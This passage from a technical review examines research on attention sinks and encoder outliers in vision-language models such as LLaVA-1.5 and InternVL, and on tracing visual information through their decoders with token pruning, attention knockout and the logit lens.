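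The studies also don't define decoder sinks by attention. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* looks for very large values at two fixed positions in a token's vector (1415 and 2533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B), where the token that opens every text sequence also has very large values. Luo and colleagues found that encoder outliers have their large values at other positions inside the decoder. By this definition, an encoder outlier would not count as a decoder sink no matter how much attention it received. This could make the two groups look more separate than they are, but it would not explain low attention that was measured directly.

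The remaining candidates are the decoder's layers and heads and how a study averages over them. A single average can hide large differences. Suppose an outlier received 4% of the image attention in 8 of the decoder's 32 layers and an even share of 0.17% in the other 24. Its average would be 1.13%, the figure that Luo and colleagues report. A researcher who looked only at those 24 layers would correctly say that the token gets no extra attention there. The same could happen with heads if only a few of them attend heavily to outliers.

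Neither Gong and colleagues nor *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* specifies which layers its claim about the decoder's attention applies to. Researchers could settle the matter by recording the attention each outlier receives in every layer and head on one set of images, with separate measurements for attention from text and from other image tokens. Work on token pruning shows that these choices greatly change the decoder's map.

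### What token pruning reveals about the rest of the map

Token pruning speeds up a vision-language model by dropping image tokens. Some pruning methods keep the tokens that receive the most [CLS] attention in the vision encoder, while others keep the tokens that receive the most attention from the text in the decoder. Researchers have therefore compared the two rankings and found that they differ in several ways.

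One difference is that the decoder attends more to image tokens late in the sequence, which come from the lower part of the picture, than to those at the beginning. Zhang and colleagues found this bias when they ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs and measured the last text token's attention to each image token, averaged over heads. The bias appeared in the first layer, was strongest in the early layers and weakened after about the tenth.

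They attribute the bias to rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the sequence. Attention scores tend to fall as the distance between two tokens grows. In LLaVA-1.5, the text comes after the image, so it is closest to the image's bottom rows. There is no reason to expect the same bias in the encoder's [CLS] map, because it is computed without the text.

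The patches that receive the most attention in these early layers are not the most useful ones. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one quarter of the image tokens at a time, the tokens from the central region gave the best results in the early layers, although the last quarter received the most attention.

Attention from text also spreads much more evenly across the image than [CLS] attention does. This remained true when Zhang and colleagues gave all image tokens the same position in the sequence to remove the effect of position, although the tilt toward the bottom of the picture disappeared. Pruning by [CLS] attention worked best on every benchmark they tried. Even with the corrected positions, pruning by attention from text did worse than random pruning on some benchmarks, notably POPE.

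Huang and colleagues found a related difference in how image tokens attend to one another. They measured how widely this attention spreads by its entropy, which is high when a token divides its attention evenly over many others. The entropy fell in the encoder's middle layers, but in the decoder it rose sharply at the start and then fluctuated. The decoder therefore does not simply repeat the encoder's shift from broad to narrow attention.

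Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LearnPruner*, are more critical of the encoder's map. They used segmentation software to separate the foreground of each picture from its background, then compared several ways of pruning image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaging the results over five benchmarks. Choosing tokens by [CLS] attention worked consistently better when they chose only from the foreground, especially when they kept few tokens. Choosing foreground tokens at random did about as well as choosing by [CLS] attention from the whole picture. We would expect this if some of the most attended tokens in the encoder are background outliers.

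They also separated the decoder's attention by its source. Over 1,000 image-text pairs, attention from other image tokens rose steeply toward the end of the sequence, while attention from text rose more gently and varied a lot between examples. A map averaged over all tokens therefore has much more of the position bias than a map of attention from text alone. Part of the steep rise comes from the mask, because only later image tokens can attend to earlier ones.

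The choice of decoder layer also had a large effect. Takezoe and colleagues took the attention map from one layer at a time, used it to choose which 10% of tokens to keep, and removed the rest at the second layer. With attention from text, the model kept over 95% of its performance when the map came from layer 8 or the layers after it. The selection was similarly good with maps from the middle layers and clearly worse with maps from the deep ones.

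Their example maps show a possible reason. In early and deep layers, most of the attention from text goes to uninformative regions of the image. In the middle layers, different words attend to the parts of the image that they describe. Huang and colleagues likewise found that the decoder's attention to the image is similar across tasks in the early layers but depends on the task in the middle ones.

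These results also resolve an apparent conflict between the two pruning studies. Zhang and colleagues call attention from text a poor guide for pruning, while Takezoe and colleagues call it a good one. But Zhang and colleagues were mainly concerned with pruning in the early layers, where it saves the most computation, and they too saw the position bias fade in deeper layers.

The layer results suggest that the encoder and decoder should agree most on background outliers outside the middle layers, where the decoder attends less to the content of the question. This is a prediction, since none of these pruning studies measured $H_i$ layer by layer. Averaging over all layers would mix maps that depend on the question with maps that largely don't, so the resulting overlap would describe neither kind well.

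Pruning experiments also reveal little about the very top of the ranking. Keeping 10% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 leaves about 58, while the overlap measures cover at most the top ten. The encoder and decoder could share several of their most attended tokens and still rank the other 500 or more very differently. This would be consistent with both the high overlap reported for a few outliers and the different results of pruning by the two maps.

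### Models that do not allow the same comparison

InstructBLIP, like MiniGPT-4, lacks the one-to-one match between image tokens and patches that $H_i$ and *F* require. Its Q-Former module compresses the encoder's 256 image tokens into 32 vectors for the decoder, so the two sets in $H_i$ have no shared members to count.

One could trace each of the 32 vectors back to the patches through the Q-Former's attention and combine these weights with the decoder's. The resulting map would again cover the picture, but any overlap with the encoder's map might come from the Q-Former rather than the decoder. Gong and colleagues tested their method for reducing hallucinations on InstructBLIP too, but they measured agreement only in LLaVA-1.5 and acknowledge that they did not study Q-Formers in detail. An improvement in InstructBLIP's answers is therefore not evidence that its two attention maps agree.

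SigLIP preserves the correspondence between patches and image tokens in models such as TinyLLaVA, but it has no [CLS] token whose attention could serve as the encoder's map. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues instead average the attention that each patch receives from all tokens. This average includes patches' attention to their neighbors, so it measures something slightly different from the attention of a single token that summarizes the image. In CLIP, the two maps would probably show the same outliers, since all tokens attend strongly to them in the later layers, but this can't be checked in SigLIP without a [CLS] token.

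Grouping tokens by norm avoids the problem, so Luo and colleagues could include SigLIP in their comparison. But their figures for SigLIP show only that the decoder attends more to tokens with large norms, not whether SigLIP's own attention also concentrates on those tokens.

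## Whether the decoder inherits its attention pattern or makes its own

If the decoder inherits its attention pattern from the encoder, removing or moving the encoder's outliers while leaving the decoder unchanged should alter the decoder's attention at the affected patches. Attaching a different decoder to the same encoder should leave the pattern roughly the same.

Any change to the encoder alters the vectors that reach the decoder, so the decoder's attention map will always change a little, and only a change at the outliers' positions counts as evidence. A new decoder comes with a newly trained projector and usually different training data, which complicates the comparison. The most convincing experiment would be to move an outlier to a chosen patch and check whether the decoder's attention moves with it.

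The decoder may partly inherit its attention pattern and partly make its own, because the encoder and projector supply the vector from which an image token's key is computed, while the decoder supplies the matrices that produce the key and the queries.

### What a large norm can do

The encoder's outliers have very long vectors, so one might expect their length to attract the decoder. In decoders of the LLaMA type, such as LLaVA-1.5's Vicuna, length can't do this directly, because each layer normalizes vectors before computing keys, as the encoder's layers do. The step is called RMSNorm:

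$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)=g\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}x_d^2}}$$

Here *D* is the number of entries in the vector, *g* is a learned list of *D* numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. (Real code adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) Multiplying *x* by a positive number *c* multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by *c*, so the result stays the same. The key and value are each a fixed matrix times this result, so they don't change either. A large norm can therefore affect attention only by changing the direction of a vector.

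One place this could happen is the projector, which has two linear layers with a nonlinear function, GELU, between them. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, turns large negative ones into nearly zero, and curves in between. The linear layers also add constants, which matter less as the input grows. Two encoder vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length can therefore point in different directions after passing through the projector.

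The outliers also start out pointing in nearly the same direction, even across images. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* compared the average CLIP outlier from each of 1,000 images and found cosine similarities above 0.99. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The decoder could learn to respond to this shared direction during training.

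Length matters again after the decoder's first layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a long vector keeps its original direction for more layers. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) are identical after normalization. If a layer adds (1, 0) to both, the short vector becomes (4, 4) and turns by about 8 degrees, while the long one becomes (31, 40) and turns by less than 1 degree.

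*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* tested this by shrinking all the projected image vectors to a hundredth of their length. The decoder's early layers then changed them much more, as they do with text, and the model understood images less well. The experiment concerns image tokens in general. The early layers would change an outlier less than its neighbors only if it were still longer than them after the projector, and a large norm in the encoder doesn't guarantee that.

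### Removing the outliers from a LLaVA encoder

Jiang and colleagues changed only the encoder in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which pairs a CLIP encoder of the type used in LLaVA-1.5 with a newer decoder, Llama 3. They identified 100 register neurons among the encoder's roughly 100,000 and moved their activations to a test-time register, an extra token that takes over the outliers' role. The decoder received the usual image tokens, now without outliers, but not the register.

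They then averaged the decoder's attention from the answer token over all layers and heads. In their example pictures, the unmodified model's attention map has bright spots where the encoder has outliers, and these spots disappear when the register is added. In one picture, the cleaner map shows that the model had located the wrong person when asked about the "man closest to us".

The decoder's weights were the same in both conditions, so the change in its attention map must come from the encoder. This is direct causal evidence of inheritance, but it consists of selected pictures. Jiang and colleagues do not report how much attention to the outliers' positions fell, or in how many images. The maps also average over every layer and head, which could hide sinks that survived in a few.

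The model's scores changed little, averaging 46.2 over eight benchmarks both with and without the register. The largest gain was on HallusionBench, a test of hallucinations and visual illusions, where the score rose from 28.6 to 29.4. The largest losses were half a point each, on a test about diagrams and a general test. The decoder can evidently do these tasks as well without those bright spots, but we can't tell from the scores where the attention went instead.

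### Sinks that use the language model's own dimensions

Language models also form attention sinks in plain text, typically at the first token. In LLaMA-2-7B, the language model behind the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, this token's hidden state has unusually large values in dimensions 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that some image tokens develop large values in the same two dimensions. As *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* explains, they used this to identify decoder sinks with the measure

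$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}x_j^2}}$$

and counted a token as a sink if $\phi$ was at least 20. A vector with entries of equal size would score 1, and the highest possible score is 64, the square root of 4,096. At the cutoff of 20, a single entry accounts for about 10% of the vector's squared length.

The language model's text sink already relied on these dimensions before the model was trained on images. An image token that becomes a sink through them therefore does so by a mechanism that was already in the decoder. This is the main reason to think that the decoder makes at least some of its own sinks.

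*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* traced how these sinks form in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their vectors align sharply with the start token's after the MLP in the decoder's second layer, although some similarity appears a few steps earlier. The five tokens most similar to the start token at that point remain among the most similar in later layers. Skipping this MLP for the sinks prevented the alignment and changed the model's average benchmark score only from 52.7 to 52.8.

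However, the same paper found that the tokens that become sinks in the decoder are already unusual when they enter it, with vectors that have a similarity above 0.95 across different images. The encoder or the projector must have given them this common direction, because the decoder has not yet processed them. They also form a different cluster from the encoder's high-norm outliers. The closest entry in the decoder's vocabulary is the word fragment "jav" for the decoder sinks and "igh" for the outliers, though neither seems to describe anything in the pictures.

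The paper's evidence supports the claim that decoder sinks do not come from the high-norm outliers, which is narrower than its conclusion that they are not inherited from the vision encoder. The second layer turns certain tokens into sinks, but the encoder and projector may affect which patches those tokens represent. Editing the encoder until it stopped producing the "jav" direction would test this.

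### One encoder with two decoders

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, come closest to testing a change of decoder. They studied ten models from newer families than LLaVA, using V*, a set of questions about small details in large photos, each with a box marking the object the question asks about. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the question's attention to the image were spread evenly. For each model, they excluded the first quarter of the layers and reported the layer where sinks received the largest share of this attention.

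InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different decoders, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Sinks received 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. On two other collections of high-resolution photos, the shares were 7% versus 41% and 4% versus 28%. If the encoder fully determined the decoder's sinks, the shares would be similar in both models.

The table gives the results for all ten models on V*. Its last column shows how much of the question's attention went to the main text sink before and after an edit that removes the image sinks. Zhang, Martin and colleagues don't report this figure for Gemma-4.

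| Model | Decoder | Sinks per image | Sinks' share of image attention | Text sink's share, before / after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% | 57% / 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% | 54% / 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% | 63% / 63% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% | 44% / 65% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% | 65% / 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 50% / 50% |
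| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% | 40% / 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 63% | – |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 66% | – |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 81% | – |

The type of decoder can't be the whole explanation, because the two smallest models with Qwen3 decoders have weak sinks. The central comparison also uses only one pair of models, since InternVL3-8B is the only model with Qwen2.5. The two InternVL models also went through different training, and if that training updated the encoder, their copies of it are no longer identical.

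The cutoff matters even more for the question of inheritance. In LLaVA-1.5, a token would need 17% of all image attention to reach the cutoff of 100 times its even share. Luo and colleagues measured an average of only 1.13% for encoder outliers, about 6.5 times an even share. Sinks of that strength would not count in this comparison, so InternVL3-8B could have several and still score 2%. The InternVL result is good evidence that the decoder largely determines whether very strong sinks appear, but it doesn't rule out weaker ones that come from the encoder.

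### Attention borrowed from the text

Zhang, Martin and colleagues also looked for the property that turns an image token into a sink. They compared each image token's key $k_j$ with the key of the text sink, $k_{t^*}$, after subtracting the average image key $\bar{k}$ from both:

$$\tilde{c}_j=\frac{\langle k_j-\bar{k},\;k_{t^*}-\bar{k}\rangle}{\lVert k_j-\bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_{t^*}-\bar{k}\rVert}$$

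This score is the cosine similarity of the two shifted keys, averaged over the heads. Its accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen sink scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary image token, so guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was at least 99% in all seven models with substantial sinks. On the same test, the norm of a token's vector inside the decoder averaged 80% and fell to 25% in one Gemma-4 model. Direction identified the sinks far more reliably than length, as we would expect from decoders that normalize their vectors.

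They then edited the keys in four models to test whether the direction causes the attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the component of the sinks' keys that pointed toward the text sink reduced the sinks' share of image attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction reduced it only to 66%. They also copied the text sink's key into eight randomly chosen image tokens, which then received 97% of the image attention. The other three models behaved similarly, although Pixtral needed an adjustment because all its image keys point away from the text sink.

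The full edit sets the component of each sink's key along the text sink's direction to the median for image tokens. It does this at every layer and leaves the sinks' queries and values unchanged. In those four models, the text sink then gained 10 to 21 percentage points of the question's attention, while attention to the object in question did not rise. The paper calls the sinks borrowed because they hold attention that would otherwise go to the text sink. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found the same in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where attention on the decoder sinks moved to text sinks in the system message once the decoder sinks were gone.

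"Not seen" means that the sinks contribute little. In the same four models, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the image attention in the layer where they were strongest but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output, because their value vectors are small. The edit changed accuracy by at most three points.

Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, so when a large image sits between the text sink and the question, the question tokens can't attend to the sink. A few image tokens act as sinks instead. In the layers without this limit, no image token receives a large share of the attention.

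Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so the whole prompt fit within reach. The text before the image then received 37% to 49% of the question's attention in those layers, up from almost nothing, and attention to the strongest image token fell by at least two thirds. The smaller image also contains less detail, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests the decoder's design can create image sinks. Gemma-4's sinks have values of ordinary size and dominate the output of their layers, so they are "seen".

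None of these experiments altered an encoder or checked whether the sinks were encoder outliers. They show what happens once a token's key points toward the text sink, but not why one patch gets such a key and another doesn't. The decoder could turn an encoder outlier's vector into such a key. The encoder would then determine which patch becomes a sink, even though the patch would draw attention because its key points toward the text sink. Pixtral's sink sits at the same grid position in every image, which suggests that the patch becomes a sink because of its position rather than because it shows blank background.

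### Two kinds of sink in LLaVA

Luo and colleagues argue that LLaVA's decoder has both inherited sinks and sinks of its own. They compared the two groups in the next-to-last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B's decoder, averaging over 300 examples. The inherited sinks, which were outlier tokens in the encoder, had large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, whatever the image or prompt. The decoder's own sinks had large values in dimensions 1415 and 2533. The two groups' large values also fell in different dimensions in TinyLLaVA-0.5B, TinyLLaVA-3B and InternVL2.5-4B.

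The encoder outliers are much less extreme than the decoder's own sinks by this measure. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's decoder, Luo and colleagues used a cutoff of 4 to find the encoder outliers and 20 to find the decoder's own sinks. An entry at the lower cutoff makes up 0.4% of a vector's squared length, compared with about 10% at the higher one. In InternVL2.5-4B, the cutoffs were 3 and 4, so the two groups may differ less there.

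Luo and colleagues found more evidence of where this pattern comes from by tracking the encoder outliers through the training of a 3-billion-parameter model with a frozen encoder. During the first stage, which trains only the projector, no dimension stood out, and the four largest changed from one checkpoint to the next. Early in the second stage, which also trains the decoder, dimension 743 reached 44.0, more than twice the next largest value. It was still by far the largest at the last reported checkpoint.

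The encoder never changed, so the outliers stayed the same throughout, but the strong reaction to them appeared only once training could adjust the decoder. In this model, the decoder therefore seems to learn inheritance rather than acquire it automatically by receiving unusual vectors. The experiment is limited because the projector also kept changing in the second stage, and the researchers tracked the size of dimensions rather than attention.

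Tokens with large values in different dimensions may still share a mechanism. Each attention head in LLaVA-1.5-7B's decoder compresses a vector of 4,096 numbers into a key of 128, which means that many different vectors produce the same key. An outlier with large values in dimension 982 and a decoder sink with large values in dimension 1415 could both have keys that point toward the start token's key. So Luo and colleagues' two groups are compatible with the single signature that Zhang, Martin and colleagues found in other models.

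Measuring the key similarity of both groups in LLaVA-1.5 would show whether they draw attention in the same way. If the outliers' keys are similar to the start token's, their attention probably comes from the text as well. If not, the decoder has a second way of favoring certain image tokens.

LLaVA's decoder most plausibly inherits part of its attention pattern from the encoder and makes the rest itself. The register experiment shows that encoder outliers can cause bright spots in the decoder's attention map, but the decoder's own sinks are probably more numerous. Gong and colleagues' 2024 explanation is therefore probably right for only a minority of the patches the decoder attends to most, and *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* disputes that it is right even for those.

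### How the pattern changes with depth and question

A single label for the whole decoder also hides differences between its layers. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, asked different questions about the same image and, for each question, took the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention in each layer (29 tokens in LLaVA-1.5). They measured the overlap between two questions' sets as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. Two random sets of 29 would overlap by less than 3%.

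The sets stayed much the same across questions in the early and late layers but changed with the question in the middle ones. For one photo, the middle layers attended to the menu board when the question was about the price of an espresso and to a clock when it was about the time.

Song and Yoo also collected the pre-softmax attention scores from many questions and generation steps in one table and calculated how much of it a single fixed pattern could account for. Across layers, this share correlated strongly with the overlap between questions (0.89 to 0.94 in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL), which they take as evidence that the sinks follow a fixed, simple structure. However, a high share doesn't necessarily indicate sinks. If every image token had nearly the same score, a single pattern would account for almost the whole table, but softmax would spread the attention almost evenly.

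Zhang, Martin and colleagues got a similar result in late layers with a stricter definition of sinks. When they replaced the question with a generic prompt, the original and new sets of sinks overlapped by 73% to 92%. In the models with Qwen3 decoders, strong sinks appeared around the middle of the decoder, lasted until the next-to-last layer and collapsed in the last. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention was most accurately focused on the relevant object around the middle of the decoder, but was no longer focused on it once the sinks dominated. In InternVL3.5-8B, attention stayed on the object while the sinks grew.

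Heads within a layer also differ. In the layer with the strongest sinks, the heads that put most of their image attention on sinks put less than an even share on the object in question, while heads that put less than half of their image attention on sinks could put 10 to 30 times an even share on the object. Averaging over heads therefore mixes two quite different types of attention map.

Stability across questions does not show that an attention pattern comes from the encoder. The vectors at the image positions are the same for every question, so any attention pattern based on them will look stable, whether the encoder or the decoder gave them the property that attracts attention. In the early layers, the decoder's bias toward the bottom of the picture would also select many of the same tokens for every question.

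The depth at which a sink appears is more informative. The keys in the decoder's first layer depend only on the vectors from the projector, their positions and fixed weights, so the encoder's output may be the cause if a patch draws unusual attention there. The decoder contributes more when a patch becomes a sink halfway through, because either earlier layers changed the patch's vector or the heads at that depth respond to a direction that earlier heads did not. By this reasoning, the strong sinks in the Qwen3-based models depend heavily on the decoder, even if the encoder influences which patches become sinks.

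### Why a blank image cannot settle the question

Giving the model a plain gray picture may not isolate the decoder. The picture contains no objects, but if the decoder still concentrates on a few patches, that doesn't by itself show that the decoder produces the pattern on its own.

But the blank picture also passes through the encoder. Encoders such as DINOv2 tend to form outliers on patches that look like their neighbors, and all the patches in a blank picture look alike. The encoder also adds position information, so its output can differ from patch to patch even when the pixels are identical. So we would expect concentrated attention on a blank picture whether the decoder inherits the pattern or makes its own.

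Comparing the blank picture with a photo doesn't show whether the decoder inherits its sinks or makes its own. If the sinks stay at the same positions in both, they could come from the decoder's position bias or from an encoder that favors certain positions. If they move, the encoder's outliers may have moved, or the decoder may be reacting to the different content.

A better control would bypass the encoder by filling all 576 image positions with copies of one ordinary projected vector. Any concentration of attention would then have to come from the decoder, including how it treats position. Researchers could next replace one copy with a real outlier's vector and move it to different positions. If the decoder's attention moved with it, the vector would be the cause. These inputs are unlike the decoder's training data, so researchers would also need to confirm the result on real photos by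 moving the outliers inside the encoder.

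## How to trace visual information through the model

An attention weight is a poor measure of how much information one token gets from another, because the value vector it multiplies may be short or uninformative, as with some of the decoder sinks described above.

In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that takes video, sound and text. They tracked the attention of the last prompt token, which produces the answer. Its attention to the video was low through most of the decoder, then jumped at layer 31 and stayed high to the end. A few attention sinks, usually at the first position of a video frame, caused the jump. When the researchers blocked this token's attention to the video from layer 31 onward, accuracy on four-choice questions did not change from 42.24%. Blocking both video and sound for all text tokens gave 42.52%.

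Attention weights also don't show indirect routes, because every layer mixes information between tokens. Suppose a word of the reply gives 5% of its attention to patch 300 and 60% to the word "clock" in the question, and "clock" drew half of its content from patch 300 a few layers earlier. The reply word then gets about six times as much from the patch through "clock" (0.60 × 0.50 = 30%) as it does directly, but its attention map shows only the 5%. Image tokens mix as well, so the vector at patch 300 may already hold information about other parts of the picture.

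### Blocking attention between chosen tokens

Attention knockout tests whether a model's answer depends on information passing from one set of tokens to another. Researchers block the second set from attending to the first, rerun the model and measure how much less likely its original answer becomes. The technique comes from 2023 work on how text-only language models recall facts.

The block goes into the mask *M* of the attention formula. Let *S* be the source tokens (for example, the image) and *T* the tokens that would draw on them (for example, the question). When token *i* attends to token *j*, the mask is

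$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } j>i,\ \text{or if } i\in T \text{ and } j\in S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The condition $j>i$ is the decoder's usual mask. The weights must still add up to one, so the attention that the blocked tokens would have received goes to other tokens.

The usual measure is the relative change in the probability of the original answer:

$$\Delta p=\frac{p_{\text{knockout}}-p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

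If blocking lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.80 to 0.20, the relative change is (0.20 − 0.80)/0.80 = −0.75, a 75% fall. This measure doesn't show whether the model's answer would change. A drop from 0.80 to 0.60 is a 25% fall, but the original answer would still be the most likely.

Blocking a single layer often has little effect because the information can still pass through other layers. Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, saw this in video models, so they blocked nine consecutive layers at a time and slid this window through the decoder. The window makes the estimate of depth less precise, since a result for layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14.

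### From the image to the question to the answer

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied knockout to four LLaVA models. Their main results come from LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose decoder has 40 layers. They used six types of question from GQA, a collection of questions about photos, averaging 920 questions per type. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly.

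Blocking the question's words from attending to the image around layers 0 to 4 lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60% on average. Blocking them near layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the six question types, and by less for questions that asked what two objects had in common or whether either of two things was present.

The last position produces the answer. Blocking its attention to the question lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking its attention to the image made almost no difference, except for a slight effect on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" In these models, visual information therefore mostly moves from the image tokens to the words of the question, and from there to the last position.

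Zhang, Yadav and colleagues then separated the patches containing the objects relevant to the question from the rest. The other patches accounted for most of the early fall, and the object patches for most of the later one. The researchers conclude that the model first adds a general impression of the picture to its representation of the question, and then adds the relevant details.

However, the "other" patches include plain background, unrelated objects and any encoder outliers outside the relevant objects, and they usually far outnumber the object patches. The early fall could come from losing a scene summary held in a few outliers or from losing hundreds of ordinary tokens at once. These patches had a weaker effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model used in most studies of outliers.

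Kaduri and colleagues studied longer answers by asking InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photos. They had a separate language model list the objects in the original and modified descriptions, then calculated an F1 score from the matches. Because these lists vary, even a barely changed description scored only about 0.8.

Blocking the generated words from attending to the image in every layer lowered the score to 0.4. The descriptions still mentioned a pigeon or a cat in a sink but left out a bagel and a tube of toothpaste. The prompt, "describe the image", contains no information about any particular photo, so the model must have stored a rough summary of the picture at the positions of the prompt's words.

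Blocking only the prompt's words from attending to the image reduced the score to zero, although the generated words could still attend to it directly. The model's output was mostly repeated apologies. But when Kaduri and colleagues allowed access to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the decoder, the score was between 0.75 and 0.81. In those middle layers, words that named an object attended most strongly to the object or within one token of it in up to 73% of cases.

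Attention weights were still useful for choosing which image tokens to keep as a group. Kaduri and colleagues kept the prompt's words and, in each layer, the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention. They then asked the model new yes-or-no questions about the photo. Accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 84.8% for the full model and 61.0% when they kept only the prompt's words.

Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5 gathers its summary in the last row of image tokens, as earlier work had suggested. These tokens can attend to all the rows above them. The researchers asked 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?" and started each reply with "It is a", so the next word had to name the object. The table gives the model's performance relative to its normal level of 1.00.

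| Blocked attention | Layers 1–10 | Layers 5–14 | Layers 11–20 | Layers 15–24 | Layers 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position to the object's tokens and their neighbors | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Last position to all other image tokens | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Last image row to the rows above | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

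Cutting off the last row had no effect, so the model doesn't need a summary there for this task. It may still form one, since a model can hold information it doesn't use.

The first row of the table seems to conflict with the results of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, who found almost no direct flow from the image to the last position. The type of question probably explains much of the difference. Many of their questions contain the possible answers, as in "wood or metal", so the model can gather the relevant visual evidence at those words. "What is on the bed?" doesn't name the object, so the model has to identify it another way. In Kaduri and colleagues' experiment, the model likewise needed the generated words to have direct access to the image in order to mention small objects.

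If this explanation is right, the two main hallucination tests depend on different routes for visual information. A POPE question names the object, so visual evidence can reach the answer through that word. In a caption scored with CHAIR, the model has to introduce the object itself and probably depends more on direct attention to the image. In both tests, the reply's attention map shows only the direct route. Gong and colleagues found attention on background patches at the word "clock", but part of the information for that word may have arrived through the prompt.

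### Video, sound and multiple choice

Visual information also passes through the question in newer models and with other kinds of input. Kim and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on video and found that information moved from the video to the question in the early-to-middle layers, then from the question to the last position in the middle-to-late layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found the same order for video with sound. But when several separate images and sound clips alternated with text, the information took parallel routes.

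With video, visual tokens from different frames also exchange information. When Kim and colleagues blocked each frame's attention to earlier frames in the first half of the decoder, accuracy fell by 18% to 61%, depending on the task. In one case, the answer changed from "stand up" to "sit on a chair". Before video training, the same model was mostly unaffected by this blocking. The decoder apparently learned to compare frames because the new task required it.

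They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the routes that had seemed important and blocking everything else. The model scored 51.2 on a video benchmark with 42% of the token-to-token connections, and 51.5 with all of them. With the same number chosen at random, it scored 40.1. This test shows that the remaining routes are sufficient, whereas an ordinary knockout shows only that a route matters.

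The model's wrong answers followed much the same route as its correct ones, from the video to the question to the last position. Kim and colleagues suspect that such errors begin earlier, when the model builds its representation of the video. They checked the route of wrong answers on only one task, but the result suggests that a wrong answer doesn't require an unusual route through the decoder.

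*From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) narrowed down which words matter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B received a video and had to choose the correct one of two Italian descriptions, which differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path.

For questions about space and causes, blocking the instruction, "Choose the correct description", from attending to the video changed accuracy by less than one point. Blocking the first description lowered it by 5 to 9 points, and blocking the instruction and both descriptions lowered it by 11 to 16. This left accuracy within four points of what the models achieved without any video, even though the reply could still attend to the video directly. Direct attention therefore added little. (The models scored below chance on questions about the order of events, so those results are harder to interpret.)

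Visual information collects mainly in the words that state the possible answers. Kim and colleagues likewise found that most of the information that reached the last position came from the correct option.

Testa and colleagues saw the strongest effects in middle-to-late layers, while Zhang, Yadav and colleagues saw them in early layers, but they measured different things. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues blocked a few layers at a time to find where the transfer happens. Testa and colleagues blocked every layer at once and checked at which depth the damage became visible in the model's provisional answer, which can be well after the layer where the loss occurred.

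### Reading vectors as words

Knockout shows that a route matters but not what travels along it. To read the content of a vector, researchers often use the logit lens. It takes a token's vector from the middle of the decoder and treats it as if it had already reached the end:

$$P_i^{(\ell)}=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}\left(h_i^{(\ell)}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position *i* after layer $\ell$, *norm* is the decoder's final normalization (which some versions omit), and $W_U$ is its vocabulary matrix. The result is a probability for every token.

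At the last position, this shows the answer forming. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probability of the correct answer in lowercase rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers. In later layers, the capitalized form replaced it, so the model determined the answer's meaning well before its capitalization.

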